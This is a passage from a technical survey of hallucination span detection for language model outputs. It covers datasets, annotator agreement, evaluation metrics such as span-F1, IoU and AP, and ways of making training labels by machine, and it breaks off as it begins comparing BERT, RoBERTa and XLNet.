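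Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, count 1,902 test answers, 499 validation answers and 3,351 training answers in Mu-SHROOM. The training answers have no labels and cover only English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Most languages have about 150 test answers, but Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi have around 100 each and no validation data. In 2025 Rykov's group described RAGTruth as the only dataset with hallucination spans that had a labelled training set. Teams that wanted to fine-tune an encoder for Mu-SHROOM therefore had to find or make their own training labels, as Kobus and colleagues did.

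A later task in the series, with 27 teams and four languages, dealt with models that take images as well as text. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) lists several token classifiers built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. At least two of these used only the text.

### How far annotators agree

RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on whether a response contained an error 91.8% of the time, but their agreement at the span level, on where the error began and ended, was only 78.8%.

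Percentages like these are hard to compare across datasets because some agreement happens by chance. If hallucinations are rare, two people who mark words at random will still agree most of the time, since both leave most words unmarked. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

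Zhou and colleagues had three bilingual annotators read machine translations from Chinese to English, alongside the Chinese source and a correct English version. The annotators labelled each translation as faithful, incomprehensible or hallucinated, and tagged every unfaithful word in the hallucinated ones. Zhou and colleagues reported a kappa of about 0.67 for the sentence labels and 0.56 for the token labels, even after practice sessions and a training session.

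For one of the two translation systems, 18% of the tokens were hallucinated and the token-level kappa was 0.58. Chance agreement at that rate is about 70%, so the annotators must have agreed on roughly 88% of tokens. RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement is only slightly higher, but it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if it is simply the share of matching verdicts. Chance agreement is lower there, at 51%, because 43% of RAGTruth's responses contain a hallucination.

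Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement was weaker on translations because annotators found it hard to tell an ungrammatical translation from a hallucinated one and didn't always understand the technical language of the patents in the data. Token-level kappa was much higher, between 0.79 and 0.83, on one-sentence news summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated.

### Why boundaries are disputed

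An error often has more than one possible correction, and each correction suggests a different span. One RAGTruth source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The generated answer recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotation covers all 58 characters of this phrase. An annotator who wanted to correct the numbers could have marked only "20 and 32". Another could have marked only "for the best pictures", because the answer is accurate without those words. All three choices are defensible, but the two shorter spans do not overlap.

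To reduce such differences, Zhou and colleagues told annotators to mark the smallest set of words whose removal or replacement would make the translation faithful. If the correct translation is "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John" and the system writes "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John", annotators should mark "and" and the second "likes". This rule produces short spans, but it doesn't settle the ultrasound case, where two small corrections work equally well.

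The annotators were also told not to be harsh. For example, they were to ignore capital letters and judge only the meaning. Mu-SHROOM's annotators were similarly lenient about spelling. Kobus and colleagues first prompted a language model to mark misspelled names, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", but dropped the instruction because the annotators had often left them unmarked.

Liu and colleagues found less systematic disagreements in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM. In one answer, the labels mark only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". The labels include percent signs and closing brackets in some places but not in others. This is partly because some answers break down into nonsense, and it is unclear which parts of a nonsensical phrase are hallucinated.

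Their alternative was to have people rewrite the answers. Forty participants corrected the 150 Chinese test answers with help from either Google or GPT-4o, four people per answer, and the researchers treated every deleted token as hallucinated. They measured agreement by the share of annotator pairs that treat a token alike. If *k* out of *n* annotators mark token *i*, its agreement is

$$a_i = 1 - \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

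The average $a_i$ was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original span labels. The second figure is very low because, with six annotators, $a_i$ cannot fall below 0.40, the value for a three-to-three split. Annotators also found more errors when rewriting. A majority deleted an average of 269 tokens per answer, compared with 195 marked by a majority in the original labels.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to span labelling, because the rewriters were different people with better search tools. Deleting is also a looser test than marking, since participants can delete statements that are true. In an example from the paper, an answer wrongly gives *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and adds that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so a strict annotator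 might have left that sentence unmarked. People may agree on deletions partly because it is clear where a whole sentence ends.

The choice of annotators also affects the labels. In the rewriting experiment, participants with a computing background deleted about 3,250 tokens over their 15 answers, and the others deleted about 4,070. Liu and colleagues suggest that the others, mostly humanities students, knew more about the history and art in the questions.

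### What disagreement does to measured accuracy

A detector can't match every annotator if they disagree about span boundaries. Rykov and colleagues had three people with master's degrees mark hallucinated spans in 100 English answers from PsiloQA, a machine-labelled dataset. The average IoU between two annotators' spans was 76.8%. A detector as good as a person would therefore score about 77% against another person's labels, and a much higher score would mostly show that it had learned one annotator's habits.

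A detector can score higher than the agreement between annotators. Majority votes and third reviews make the final labels more consistent than any one person's, and a detector trained on the same team's work can learn conventions such as RAGTruth's rule on empty fields. Current detectors also make errors that annotator disagreement doesn't explain. Dong and colleagues list a span-F1 of 58.9% for the larger LettuceDetect model on RAGTruth, well below the 78.8% agreement between annotators, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

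Label noise also affects training. Dong and colleagues trained a language model to find hallucinated spans over several attempts, with hints from a second model between attempts. They stopped giving hints once the span-F1 for an answer passed a threshold (0.6 in their example), so that the model would not learn to reproduce annotation mistakes.

### What human labels cost

Niu and colleagues paid RAGTruth's annotators $25 an hour but did not publish the total cost. Rykov and colleagues, who did not work on RAGTruth, roughly estimate that the question-answering part cost $3,000. This is probably too low. At $25 an hour, $3,000 pays for 120 hours. Two annotators labelled each of the 5,934 answers, so each would have had about 36 seconds per answer. The answers average 119 words, so reading alone would have taken most of that time.

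Liu and colleagues' participants took about four minutes per answer. At that speed and RAGTruth's wage, the same work would cost around $20,000. This is probably an overestimate, since the participants had to look up facts and write corrections, while RAGTruth's annotators were given the relevant passages. Neither figure includes the vendor's fee, the third reviews or the time spent writing guidelines.

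### Span-F1, IoU, AP and response-level F1

Span-F1 and IoU both start from two sets of character positions. Let *T* be the characters that the annotators marked and *P* the characters that the detector marked. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|T|},$$

$$\text{span-}F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}.$$

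RAGTruth's span-level results use span-F1, and Mu-SHROOM's organisers scored the hard labels by IoU. On a single answer the two carry the same information, because

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}.$$

IoU is lower than F1 unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap. For example, an F1 of 0.67 corresponds to an IoU of 0.50.

Response-level F1 ignores positions. It counts whole answers, with TP for faulty answers in which the detector marked something, FP for clean answers in which it marked something, and FN for faulty answers in which it marked nothing:

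$$\text{response-level } F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

Suppose the true hallucination runs from character 40 to 60 and the detector marks characters 50 to 80. The true span has 20 characters, the predicted span has 30, and they share 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 / 30 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 10 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Span-F1 | 2 × 10 / (30 + 20) | 0.40 |
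| IoU | 10 / 40 | 0.25 |
| Response-level verdict | The answer contains a hallucination, and the detector marked one | Correct |

The response-level verdict would still be correct if the detector had marked characters 100 to 130, where there is no error at all.

These scores depend on the detector's threshold. Average precision, or AP, does not. It ranks all tokens (or characters) from the highest hallucination score to the lowest and calculates precision and recall after each position in the ranking:

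$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall when the detector flags only the top *k* tokens. Suppose an answer has six tokens, two of them hallucinated, and these come first and third in the ranking. Precision is 1 at the first position, where recall rises from 0 to 0.5, and 2/3 at the third, where recall rises from 0.5 to 1. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83.

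AP is useful for comparing detectors whose probabilities are on different scales. Lowering the threshold, for example, raised the IoU of Kobus and colleagues' classifier but would not have changed its AP. However, a user has to choose a threshold, and AP does not measure how well that choice will work.

For the soft labels, Mu-SHROOM also uses the Spearman rank correlation between the detector's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each piece of text (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). A detector scores well by giving its highest probabilities to the text that most annotators marked and lower ones to the disputed edges.

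### The gap between finding an error and locating it

On real data, response-level scores are usually much higher than span-level ones. Ivanov and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-base on ToolHACE, their dataset of answers based on the output of software tools. The model scored 94.6% at the response level and 65.5% at the span level. The gap was widest for answers that contradict the tool's output, where the scores were 91.1% and 53.8%.

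The two scores are not strictly comparable, and some of the 29-point gap comes from the scoring rules. Ivanov and colleagues count a predicted span as correct only if its IoU with a true span is above 0.75, so the prediction in the worked example above would count as both a false alarm and a miss. However, their span score covers only hallucinated answers for which the detector also identified the type of error correctly, so false alarms in clean answers do not lower it.

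RAGTruth allows a cleaner comparison between response-level F1 and span-F1, because both are computed on the same test responses and span-F1 gives partial credit for partial overlap. The larger LettuceDetect model scores 79.2% at the response level and 58.9% at the span level, which is still a gap of about 20 points.

### How averaging and clean answers change a score

There are two common ways to combine results from many answers. A pooled score adds up the characters from all answers and calculates F1 once, so answers with long hallucinations have the most influence. A mean score calculates F1 for each answer and averages the results, so an answer with a wrong date counts as much as one with a wrong paragraph.

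Suppose answer A has 100 hallucinated characters and the detector marks exactly those. Answer B has 10, but the detector marks 10 other characters instead. The table shows how the scores change when the test set also includes an answer with no hallucinations.

| Test set | Pooled F1 | Mean over all answers | Mean over faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and a clean answer with nothing marked | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
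| A, B and a clean answer with 20 characters marked | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When the detector marks nothing in a clean answer, F1 is zero divided by zero, so a scoring program needs a special rule. In the table, such an answer scores 1, as it does in Dong and colleagues' training reward. A score of 0 would penalize a correct prediction. The last column excludes clean answers, so false alarms on them don't affect it.

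Clean answers also affect response-level F1, because each one is a chance for a false alarm. In RAGTruth, 66% of the responses from Mistral 7B contain a hallucination, compared with 14% of those from GPT-4. A detector that flags 90% of faulty responses and 10% of clean ones, whichever model wrote them, would have a response-level F1 of 0.92 on Mistral's responses and 0.71 on GPT-4's, because a larger share of its alarms on GPT-4's responses would be false. The same detector will therefore score higher on a test set with many faulty responses than on the output of a generator that seldom hallucinates.

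Mu-SHROOM is an extreme case because its organisers selected answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. A detector that marks too much text as hallucinated loses few points on such data. Kobus and colleagues wrote that their methods still needed testing on a balanced dataset, with a substantial share of answers without hallucinations.

### The share of hallucinated tokens

A detector that flags every token has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of tokens that are hallucinated. If that share is *q*, its F1 is

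$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

This is a useful baseline for any published score. The table compares it with the token-level F1 of Zhou and colleagues' detector on their six test sets.

| Text and the system that wrote it | Hallucinated tokens | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, standard Transformer | 18.1% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Translations, mBART | 11.1% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
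| Summaries, PtGen | 46.1% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 46.7% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The detector's F1 of 0.42 on mBART's translations is more than double the baseline, although it looks like the detector's worst result. On the summaries, its scores are mostly above 0.60, but flagging every word would have scored about as well, and slightly better in two cases. The detector can still be useful on summaries, because flagging every word doesn't help a reader find the errors. F1 doesn't show this difference well when about half the tokens are hallucinated.

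The same thing happens with whole answers. On RAGTruth's data-to-text task, flagging every response would give a response-level F1 of about 0.81 at the full collection's hallucination rate. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in that task's test set, and it scored an F1 of 0.78 with 100% recall and 64% precision, so it must have flagged all or nearly all of the responses. AP has a similar baseline, since a random ranking scores about *q* on average.

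### Comparing numbers from different papers

Two papers can both report "F1 for hallucinated spans" but compute it differently. Niu and colleagues count overlapping characters, while Ivanov and colleagues count whole spans that match closely enough. Zhou and colleagues count words, and treat a word as flagged if any of its subwords is flagged. Character counts give long words more weight than short ones, so one long, wrong surname can affect the score more than several wrong dates.

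Two scores on the same dataset may come from different parts of it. Rykov and colleagues use only RAGTruth's question-answering part, with 900 test responses, while Dong and colleagues test on all 2,700. The larger LettuceDetect model has a span-F1 of 64.4% on question answering and 44.6% on summarization, so the choice of part can matter more than the choice of detector. The Mu-SHROOM organisers scored each language separately, according to *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), and an average over four languages can't be compared with an average over 14.

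Small differences may also be due to chance. If a detector's IoU has a standard deviation of 0.35 across answers, which is plausible when many answers score near 0 or 1, the 95% margin of error on its average over 150 test answers is about ±0.06. Two teams a few hundredths apart on one Mu-SHROOM language could easily rank in the opposite order on another 150 answers. To rank two detectors reliably, researchers need both detectors' outputs on the same answers, scored by the same program, so that they can compare them answer by answer.

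## Training labels made by machine

Human labels with exact spans cover only a few kinds of text, so many detectors train on labels that a program produced. There are four main ways to produce these labels.

| Method | Starting text | How a token gets its label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling (Zhou and colleagues) | A correct translation or summary | A model refills hidden words, and a program marks every word that changed | Synonyms count as errors |
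| Localised edits (Kovács and colleagues) | A correct answer | A language model proposes a wrong replacement for a short phrase, and the label covers the replacement | The data contain only the errors the prompt asks for |
| Marking real answers (Rykov and colleagues) | Answers with the generators' own errors | A language model compares the answer with a source and marks the errors | The detector learns that model's mistakes |
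| Averaging several models (Min and colleagues) | Answers with the generators' own errors | Several language models mark the errors, and a program averages their marks | Weak models blur the labels |

### Refilling hidden words

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues had no labelled training data, so they introduced errors into correct translations and summaries. A program hid some of the words, and BART, a model pretrained to restore damaged text, rewrote the sentence. BART had no access to the source, so it filled the gaps with anything that fit the sentence. For translations, the program hid up to 60% of a sentence's words and replaced up to 30% with random ones. For summaries, the limits were 40% and 20%.

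Suppose the correct text is "She moved to Lisbon in 2010". With "Lisbon" hidden, BART writes "She moved to Porto with her sister in 2010". The labels come from the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the new text back into the original. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first *i* words of the new text **t′** and the first *j* words of the original **t**. Then

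$$D_{i,j} = \min\begin{cases} D_{i-1,j} + 1 & \text{(delete } t'_i\text{)} \\ D_{i,j-1} + 1 & \text{(insert } t_j\text{)} \\ D_{i-1,j-1} + [t'_i \neq t_j] & \text{(keep or replace } t'_i\text{)} \end{cases}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. The program calculates all these distances and traces the cheapest path back from the end. Every word that the path deletes or replaces gets the label 1.

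| New text | She | moved | to | Porto | with | her | sister | in | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | keep | keep | keep | replace | delete | delete | delete | keep | keep |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is 4. Another path of the same length deletes "Porto with her" and replaces "sister", but it leads to the same labels.

These labels mark changed words, even when the change introduces no error. If BART writes "She relocated to Lisbon in 2010", the word "relocated" is labeled 1 although the meaning is the same. In a summary, "with her sister" is labeled 1 even if the article mentions the sister, because the program does not use the article. If BART leaves out "in 2010", the edit path only inserts words, so every label is 0. Zhou and colleagues accepted some wrong labels because the data still trained a useful detector.

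During training, their detector also saw the correct text, with some words dropped to prevent a direct comparison. The correct text probably helps because some labels can't be explained from the source alone. For example, nothing in the source makes "relocated" wrong, but the correct text has "moved" in its place. On summaries, detection was poor when the correct text was left out of training, and dropping some of its words was crucial when it was included.

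The dropout rate made little difference on translations, probably because of a second precaution. BART refilled the output of a translation model instead of the correct translation, so the text differed from the correct version in wording as well as errors. This raised F1 on one test set from 63.70% to 65.75%. But when BART refilled summaries written by another model, F1 fell from 61.70% to 38.16%, and recall from 67% to 29%. Summarization models hallucinate too, and any hallucination that BART left unchanged got the label 0.

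### How well infilling worked

Zhou and colleagues compared their detector with three simple methods. Word alignment flags a word if no source word has a similar vector. Word overlap flags a word that doesn't appear in the source, with a dictionary step first for translations. Synonym matching also accepts synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. The last column of the table is for a combined method, which flags a word if either the detector or synonym matching does.

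| F1 (%) on output from | Word alignment | Word overlap | Synonym matching | Detector | Detector or synonym matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, standard Transformer | 29.47 | 9.14 | – | 65.75 | – |
| Translation, mBART | 9.93 | 3.24 | – | 41.92 | – |
| Summaries, PtGen | 38.92 | 57.22 | 59.54 | 63.66 | 64.72 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 37.94 | 54.25 | 63.73 | 65.94 | 69.37 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 34.47 | 53.79 | 58.66 | 61.70 | 63.88 |
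| Summaries, BERTS2S | 35.81 | 55.13 | 53.07 | 55.45 | 56.49 |

The detector far outperformed simple rules on translations, because such rules are poor at comparing words across two languages. On summaries, it beat synonym matching by only two to four points. Most hallucinated words in summaries are nouns, and a noun that doesn't appear in the article is easy to find by lookup. RoBERTa's 512-token limit also put the detector at a disadvantage by cutting an average of 158 tokens from each article.

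The combined method has the best F1 on summaries, mostly because it flags more words. Its recall is 88% to 90%, but its precision is only about four points above the share of hallucinated words, which is the precision a method would get by flagging every word. The detector alone has precision 10 to 12 points above that share, so it is better at telling hallucinated words from correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues also used the detector to improve translation models. They had only 870 translated sentences from Chinese patents, so they trained a first model partly on these and had it translate 2.9 million more patent sentences. They then trained a second model on those translations, which contained errors, but ignored the loss on every word the detector flagged. The second model therefore didn't learn to produce those words but still learned from the rest of the sentence.

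| Training of the second model | BLEU | Words flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| On all words | 19.31 | 10.00% |
| Without whole sentences that had a high loss | 19.91 | 8.26% |
| Without the loss on flagged words | 20.32 | 6.37% |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, so the one-point gain is independent evidence that the labels are useful. The fall in flagged words is weaker evidence, because the same detector was used both to select the words to ignore and to measure the fall. Deleting the flagged words from the training text worked less well, probably because it left ungrammatical sentences. The method helped most on very noisy data. For a Sinhala-to-English model trained on web sentence pairs containing 10 million English words, it raised BLEU from a useless 0.14 to a still poor 5.18.

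### Localised edits with known positions

Researchers can now use language models to create more deliberate errors. Kovács and colleagues give a model a correct answer, its source and a type of error, such as a wrong number. The model returns a phrase from the answer and a replacement for it, and a program makes the substitution. For the correct answer "The museum opened in 1978", the model might return "1978" and "1987". The label starts and ends exactly where the replacement does. The rest of the answer stays the same, so no other words can be mislabeled as errors because of rephrasing.

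The program rejects an edit if:

- the original phrase is missing from the answer or occurs more than once, so that its position is unclear
- the replacement changes nothing
- the replacement covers too much of the answer (the prompt sets a limit of 30%)
- an invented name already appears in the source, and so may be real
- the new text contains a hint such as "incorrect".

About half of the attempted edits to programming answers pass.

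Conversely, correct names can look invented. A programming answer may call a function from a file outside the source text, and a detector can't tell it from a made-up one. Kovács and colleagues therefore add the definitions of the functions an answer uses, taken from the project before the fix, along with documentation for outside libraries.

The finished collection has 74,285 new examples, half of them with errors. For the 18,524 programming examples, the correct answers are fixes that developers made to open-source projects. For the others, based on tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia, a language model wrote the answers that count as correct. Any hallucinations in those answers have the label 0.

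Before release, Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 programming examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, and the flagged cases were judged blind in a second round. The researchers decided the contested ones by checking the project's code. Of 44 disputed hallucinations, 41 were real and three matched the original code. The researchers removed 23 examples and 23 invalid spans, and relabelled five examples as free of errors.

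The reviewers' most common correction was to tighten span boundaries, which they did in 235 places. The reviewed set has about 1,000 faulty answers with just under two spans each, so roughly one span in eight was too wide. Nobody reviewed the training data this way. If its labels have the same flaw, a detector trained on them learns to mark somewhat too much text.

### Real errors marked by a language model

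The errors in PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages by Rykov and colleagues, are ones that models made when answering questions, not ones inserted on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o read Wikipedia passages and wrote an easy, a medium and a hard question about each, along with the answers. Then 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, which led to many errors. For example, one model answered that the printmaker Lillian Richter was born in 1932, but the passage says 1915. Finally, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the passage and its own answer, and copied out the model's answer with tags around the wrong words.

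A model can alter text while copying it, so a program removed the tags from each answer and discarded any answer that no longer matched the original. It also discarded answers with unpaired tags or empty spans. Another model removed refusals, opinion questions, and questions that made no sense without the passage, such as one about "the final match". The filters removed 6,575 examples and left 63,792 for training. Labelling with GPT-4o cost about $535, or less than a cent per example.

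Rykov and colleagues also used the three people's marks on 100 English answers to check GPT-4o's labels. Measured against the combined marks, which included every character that any of the three had marked, the labels had an AP of 84.3% and an IoU of 71.0%. That IoU is only a little lower than the average of 76.8% between two people, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because only the first uses the combined marks. The check didn't cover the other 13 languages, and Rykov and colleagues warn that GPT-4o is better at some languages than others.

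GPT-4o chose PsiloQA's questions, wrote the reference answers and judged the results, so a misreading of a passage could carry through all three steps. The mix of answers is also unusual, since only about 14,000 contain no error. This mix may be one reason for a problem reported in *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), where a detector trained on PsiloQA marked far too much text as hallucinated when hallucinations were rare.

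ZaandaTeika provides a more direct comparison with human labels. This project had the open model gpt-oss-120b mark the errors in the RAGTruth training answers, ignoring the human labels. The same model then made a second, stricter pass in which it could only remove marks. For summaries, a smaller model also removed the marks from any span that followed from the article. This left 14,633 examples, which ZaandaTeika used to train the same encoder that the larger LettuceDetect model uses.

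| Labels on the RAGTruth training answers | Response-level F1 | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human (LettuceDetect, large) | 79.2% | 58.9% |
| Language model (ZaandaTeika) | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Replacing the human labels lowered the score by one point for finding faulty answers and by almost four for locating the errors. The true drop may be slightly larger, because ZaandaTeika used the RAGTruth test set to choose the checkpoint. Results were weakest on summaries, with a span-level recall of 32% and a precision of 65%. Both extra steps for summaries only remove marks, so they reduce false labels but can't recover errors the first pass missed.

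### Averaging several models

Labels from a single model reflect that model's blind spots, so Min and colleagues asked four models, which they call critics, to quote the wrong parts of solutions to mathematics problems. The critics often misquoted, usually in formulas or line breaks. Only 27% of the weakest critic's quotations matched the solution exactly, compared with 96% of GPT-4.1's. One critic, o4-mini, then corrected all the quotations in up to three rounds, after which at least 96% of each critic's quotations matched.

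Each token's label is a weighted average of the critics' marks,

$$\bar{a}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, a_{i,k}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

where $a_{i,k}$ is the share of critic *k*'s attempts in which it marked token *i*. The weights can be equal, or a program can choose them to minimize the squared difference from labels by stronger and more expensive models on a small sample. Suppose only the best of four critics notices an error. With equal weights its label is 0.25, which counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. If the best critic has a learned weight of 0.6, the label is 0.60 and the error survives.

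Min and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by their F1 against those of the stronger models.

| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1, o4-mini and QwQ-32B | 66.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 70.0% | 78.8% |

Each weaker critic made the labels worse when all critics had equal weight. With learned weights, they did little harm but didn't help either, and two critics were as good as four. Adding a second critic was still useful, because detectors trained on the weighted labels did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone.

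Labels for mathematics can also be checked against each problem's known final answer, a check that most subjects don't allow. Min and colleagues discarded solutions with a wrong final answer if the critics had found no error or if no token reached a score of 0.5. They then added a small number of correct solutions, which brought the total to about 49,000 samples. This filter improves the labels but removes errors that critics miss or disagree about, so the detector trains on fewer hard cases.

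The test labels also come from models, GPT-5 and o3. People rated a sample of these labels at 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for programming. However, the raters had help from another language model, and judging existing labels is easier than finding errors from scratch.

### Shortcuts in made data

Machine-generated training data can contain clues that let a detector predict the label without checking the source. A detector that learns these clues scores well on test data made the same way but fails on other data.

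Ivanov and colleagues found two of these in ToolHACE. Most of its examples come from an existing collection of conversations in which a model uses software tools. To create a contradiction, they usually change the tool's output and leave the answer alone, as in the colour converter example. The error can't be detected from the answer's wording alone, because the answer was correct before the change. Other errors require new text. In the "missing tool" class, the answer includes an offer, written by a language model, to do something that no available tool can do.

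In 99% of these examples, the answer ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found nearly the whole class by looking for those three words. Ivanov and colleagues replaced the phrase with other wordings and recalculated the span positions. They also put the same kinds of offer into correct answers and added the necessary tools to those conversations, so the detector has to check the list of tools to distinguish legitimate offers from hallucinated ones.

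Answer length predicted two other classes. Answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues corrected this by adding twins, which pair the same answer with a different source. For example, if a weather tool returns "sunny, 25°C" and the answer adds that this is typical for the season, the tool's output in the twin also includes the remark about the season, so the answer is fully supported. For omissions, they shortened the request and the tool's output until the answer was complete. Each answer now occurs with both labels, so its length no longer predicts the label.

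A detector can learn to rely on length from real errors as well as artificial ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers by language models tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. This shortcut works until the detector is used on a generator that writes long, correct answers.

A simple test is to see how well the labels can be predicted from the answers alone. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes such a test by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, their program used only length, negation and hedging words to pick out the incorrect one. It was right 71.5% of the time without using the question, compared with 50% for guessing. They then removed the most predictable pairs until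 the figure fell to 52.8%. For a grounded detector, the equivalent test is to train a second detector without the source. If it does nearly as well, the labels can be predicted without checking the answers against the source.

The model that inserts the errors might also leave traces of its style. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific peer reviews, checked for this by training detectors on errors from one model and testing them on errors from two others. Token-level F1 changed by no more than 0.02, so the detectors probably don't rely on traces specific to one model. However, all three models followed the same instructions, so this test would miss any traces that come from the instructions.

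### Injected and natural errors

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort datasets by where their errors come from. Natural datasets contain errors that generators made in ordinary use, while synthetic datasets contain errors that someone inserted. PsiloQA counts as semi-natural because the generators made the errors themselves, but the researchers provoked them by withholding the passage.

Injected errors are usually small, because small errors are easy to label. The infilled sentence about Lisbon, for example, keeps five of its six original words. Real translation systems sometimes fail completely, for instance by repeating themselves or producing text unrelated to the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts an objection by Guerreiro and colleagues that infilled errors are fundamentally different from these failures. *HAD* (2025) acknowledges a related weakness in its family of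 detectors, which are trained on synthetic data. They look for a single hallucinated span, while real outputs often contain several.

Some errors have no clear span. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) looked at 40 wrong medical answers that it classes as natural. Most reverse a study's whole conclusion, for instance by saying that one part of a knee implant has no effect on alignment and another part determines it. Three language models marked the errors in these answers and agreed closely (average F1 0.87), but a human check of 18 spans accepted only one. Agreement among models is thus poor evidence that their labels are right, at least for errors of this kind, and averaging their labels would not have helped. *MedHal-Loc* uses injected errors for its main test because their positions are certain, but this leaves out the errors that are hardest to locate.

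Ivanov and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared the error types in ToolHACE's synthetic test data with those in real answers from small models.

| Type of error | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| Offer that no tool supports | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Omission | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Contradiction | 10.6% | 14.2% |

The proportions of synthetic and real errors are fairly close, but that doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the synthetic errors can stand in for real ones. A dataset's builders can choose its proportions, and an injected contradiction may still look different from a real one.

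Training on injected errors and testing on real ones is more informative. *HalluPeer* did this with 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A detector trained only on injected errors found all 20, so some of what it learned carries over to real errors. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so fewer than one in 13 of its alarms was correct. The detector was a large decoder that classified whole reviews, and an encoder might do better or worse.

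Using real errors may matter more than using human labels. ZaandaTeika kept RAGTruth's real errors but replaced the human labels, and lost almost four points of span-F1. Zhou and colleagues replaced both the errors and the labels in an experiment on translation quality estimation. Their encoder had an F1 of 50.8% for wrong words when trained on 13,442 machine translations with labels from human corrections, and 37.1%, almost 14 points lower, when trained on infilled errors. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and quality estimation also covers clumsy wording, which infilling doesn't imitate well. Still, a developer who has real outputs from the generator they want to check would probably get better results by having a language model label those outputs than by inserting errors into correct text.

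### How many examples are enough

The same experiment shows that using more synthetic data doesn't necessarily make up for the difference. The infilled training set drew on the 13,442 corrected translations and 50,000 further sentences, nearly five times as much text as the human-labelled set, but training on it still gave worse results.

Min and colleagues measured the effect of quantity by training detectors on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of a training set and testing them on four mathematics benchmarks. F1 rose steadily up to about half of the data and much more slowly after that. The test used only one of their three sources of problems, so the gains slowed well before 25,000 solutions. Their detectors are decoders with billions of parameters, though. All the solutions also came from one generator, so more of them may have added little new information.

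The best clue to how much training data an encoder needs comes from PsiloQA, which has very different amounts for each language. Rykov and colleagues trained one multilingual encoder on all the languages together and separate copies on each language alone. German has only about 1,500 examples, and training on all languages raised its IoU from 39.7% to 55.0%. Six languages with roughly 5,000 to 7,000 examples each gained between 3 and 10 points, while English, with nearly 23,000, lost about one point. So a few thousand short answers were too few, and by about 20,000 the encoder no longer gained from the other languages' examples. More English examples might still have helped, especially on longer answers or other tasks.

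## BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet compared on the same data

Two studies each trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same examples, so the encoders can be compared directly. Liu and colleagues used HaDeS, the reference-free dataset, where the detector sees no source. Das and colleagues used chatbot replies and gave the detector the conversation and relevant facts.

### How HaDeS was built

Liu and colleagues began with passages from English Wikipedia. A program hid some of the words and names, and BERT-base filled each gap with one of its ten most likely choices. A longer list would have given more varied replacements but also more incoherent ones. A final step removed passages that were ungrammatical or made no sense overall, which left about a million.

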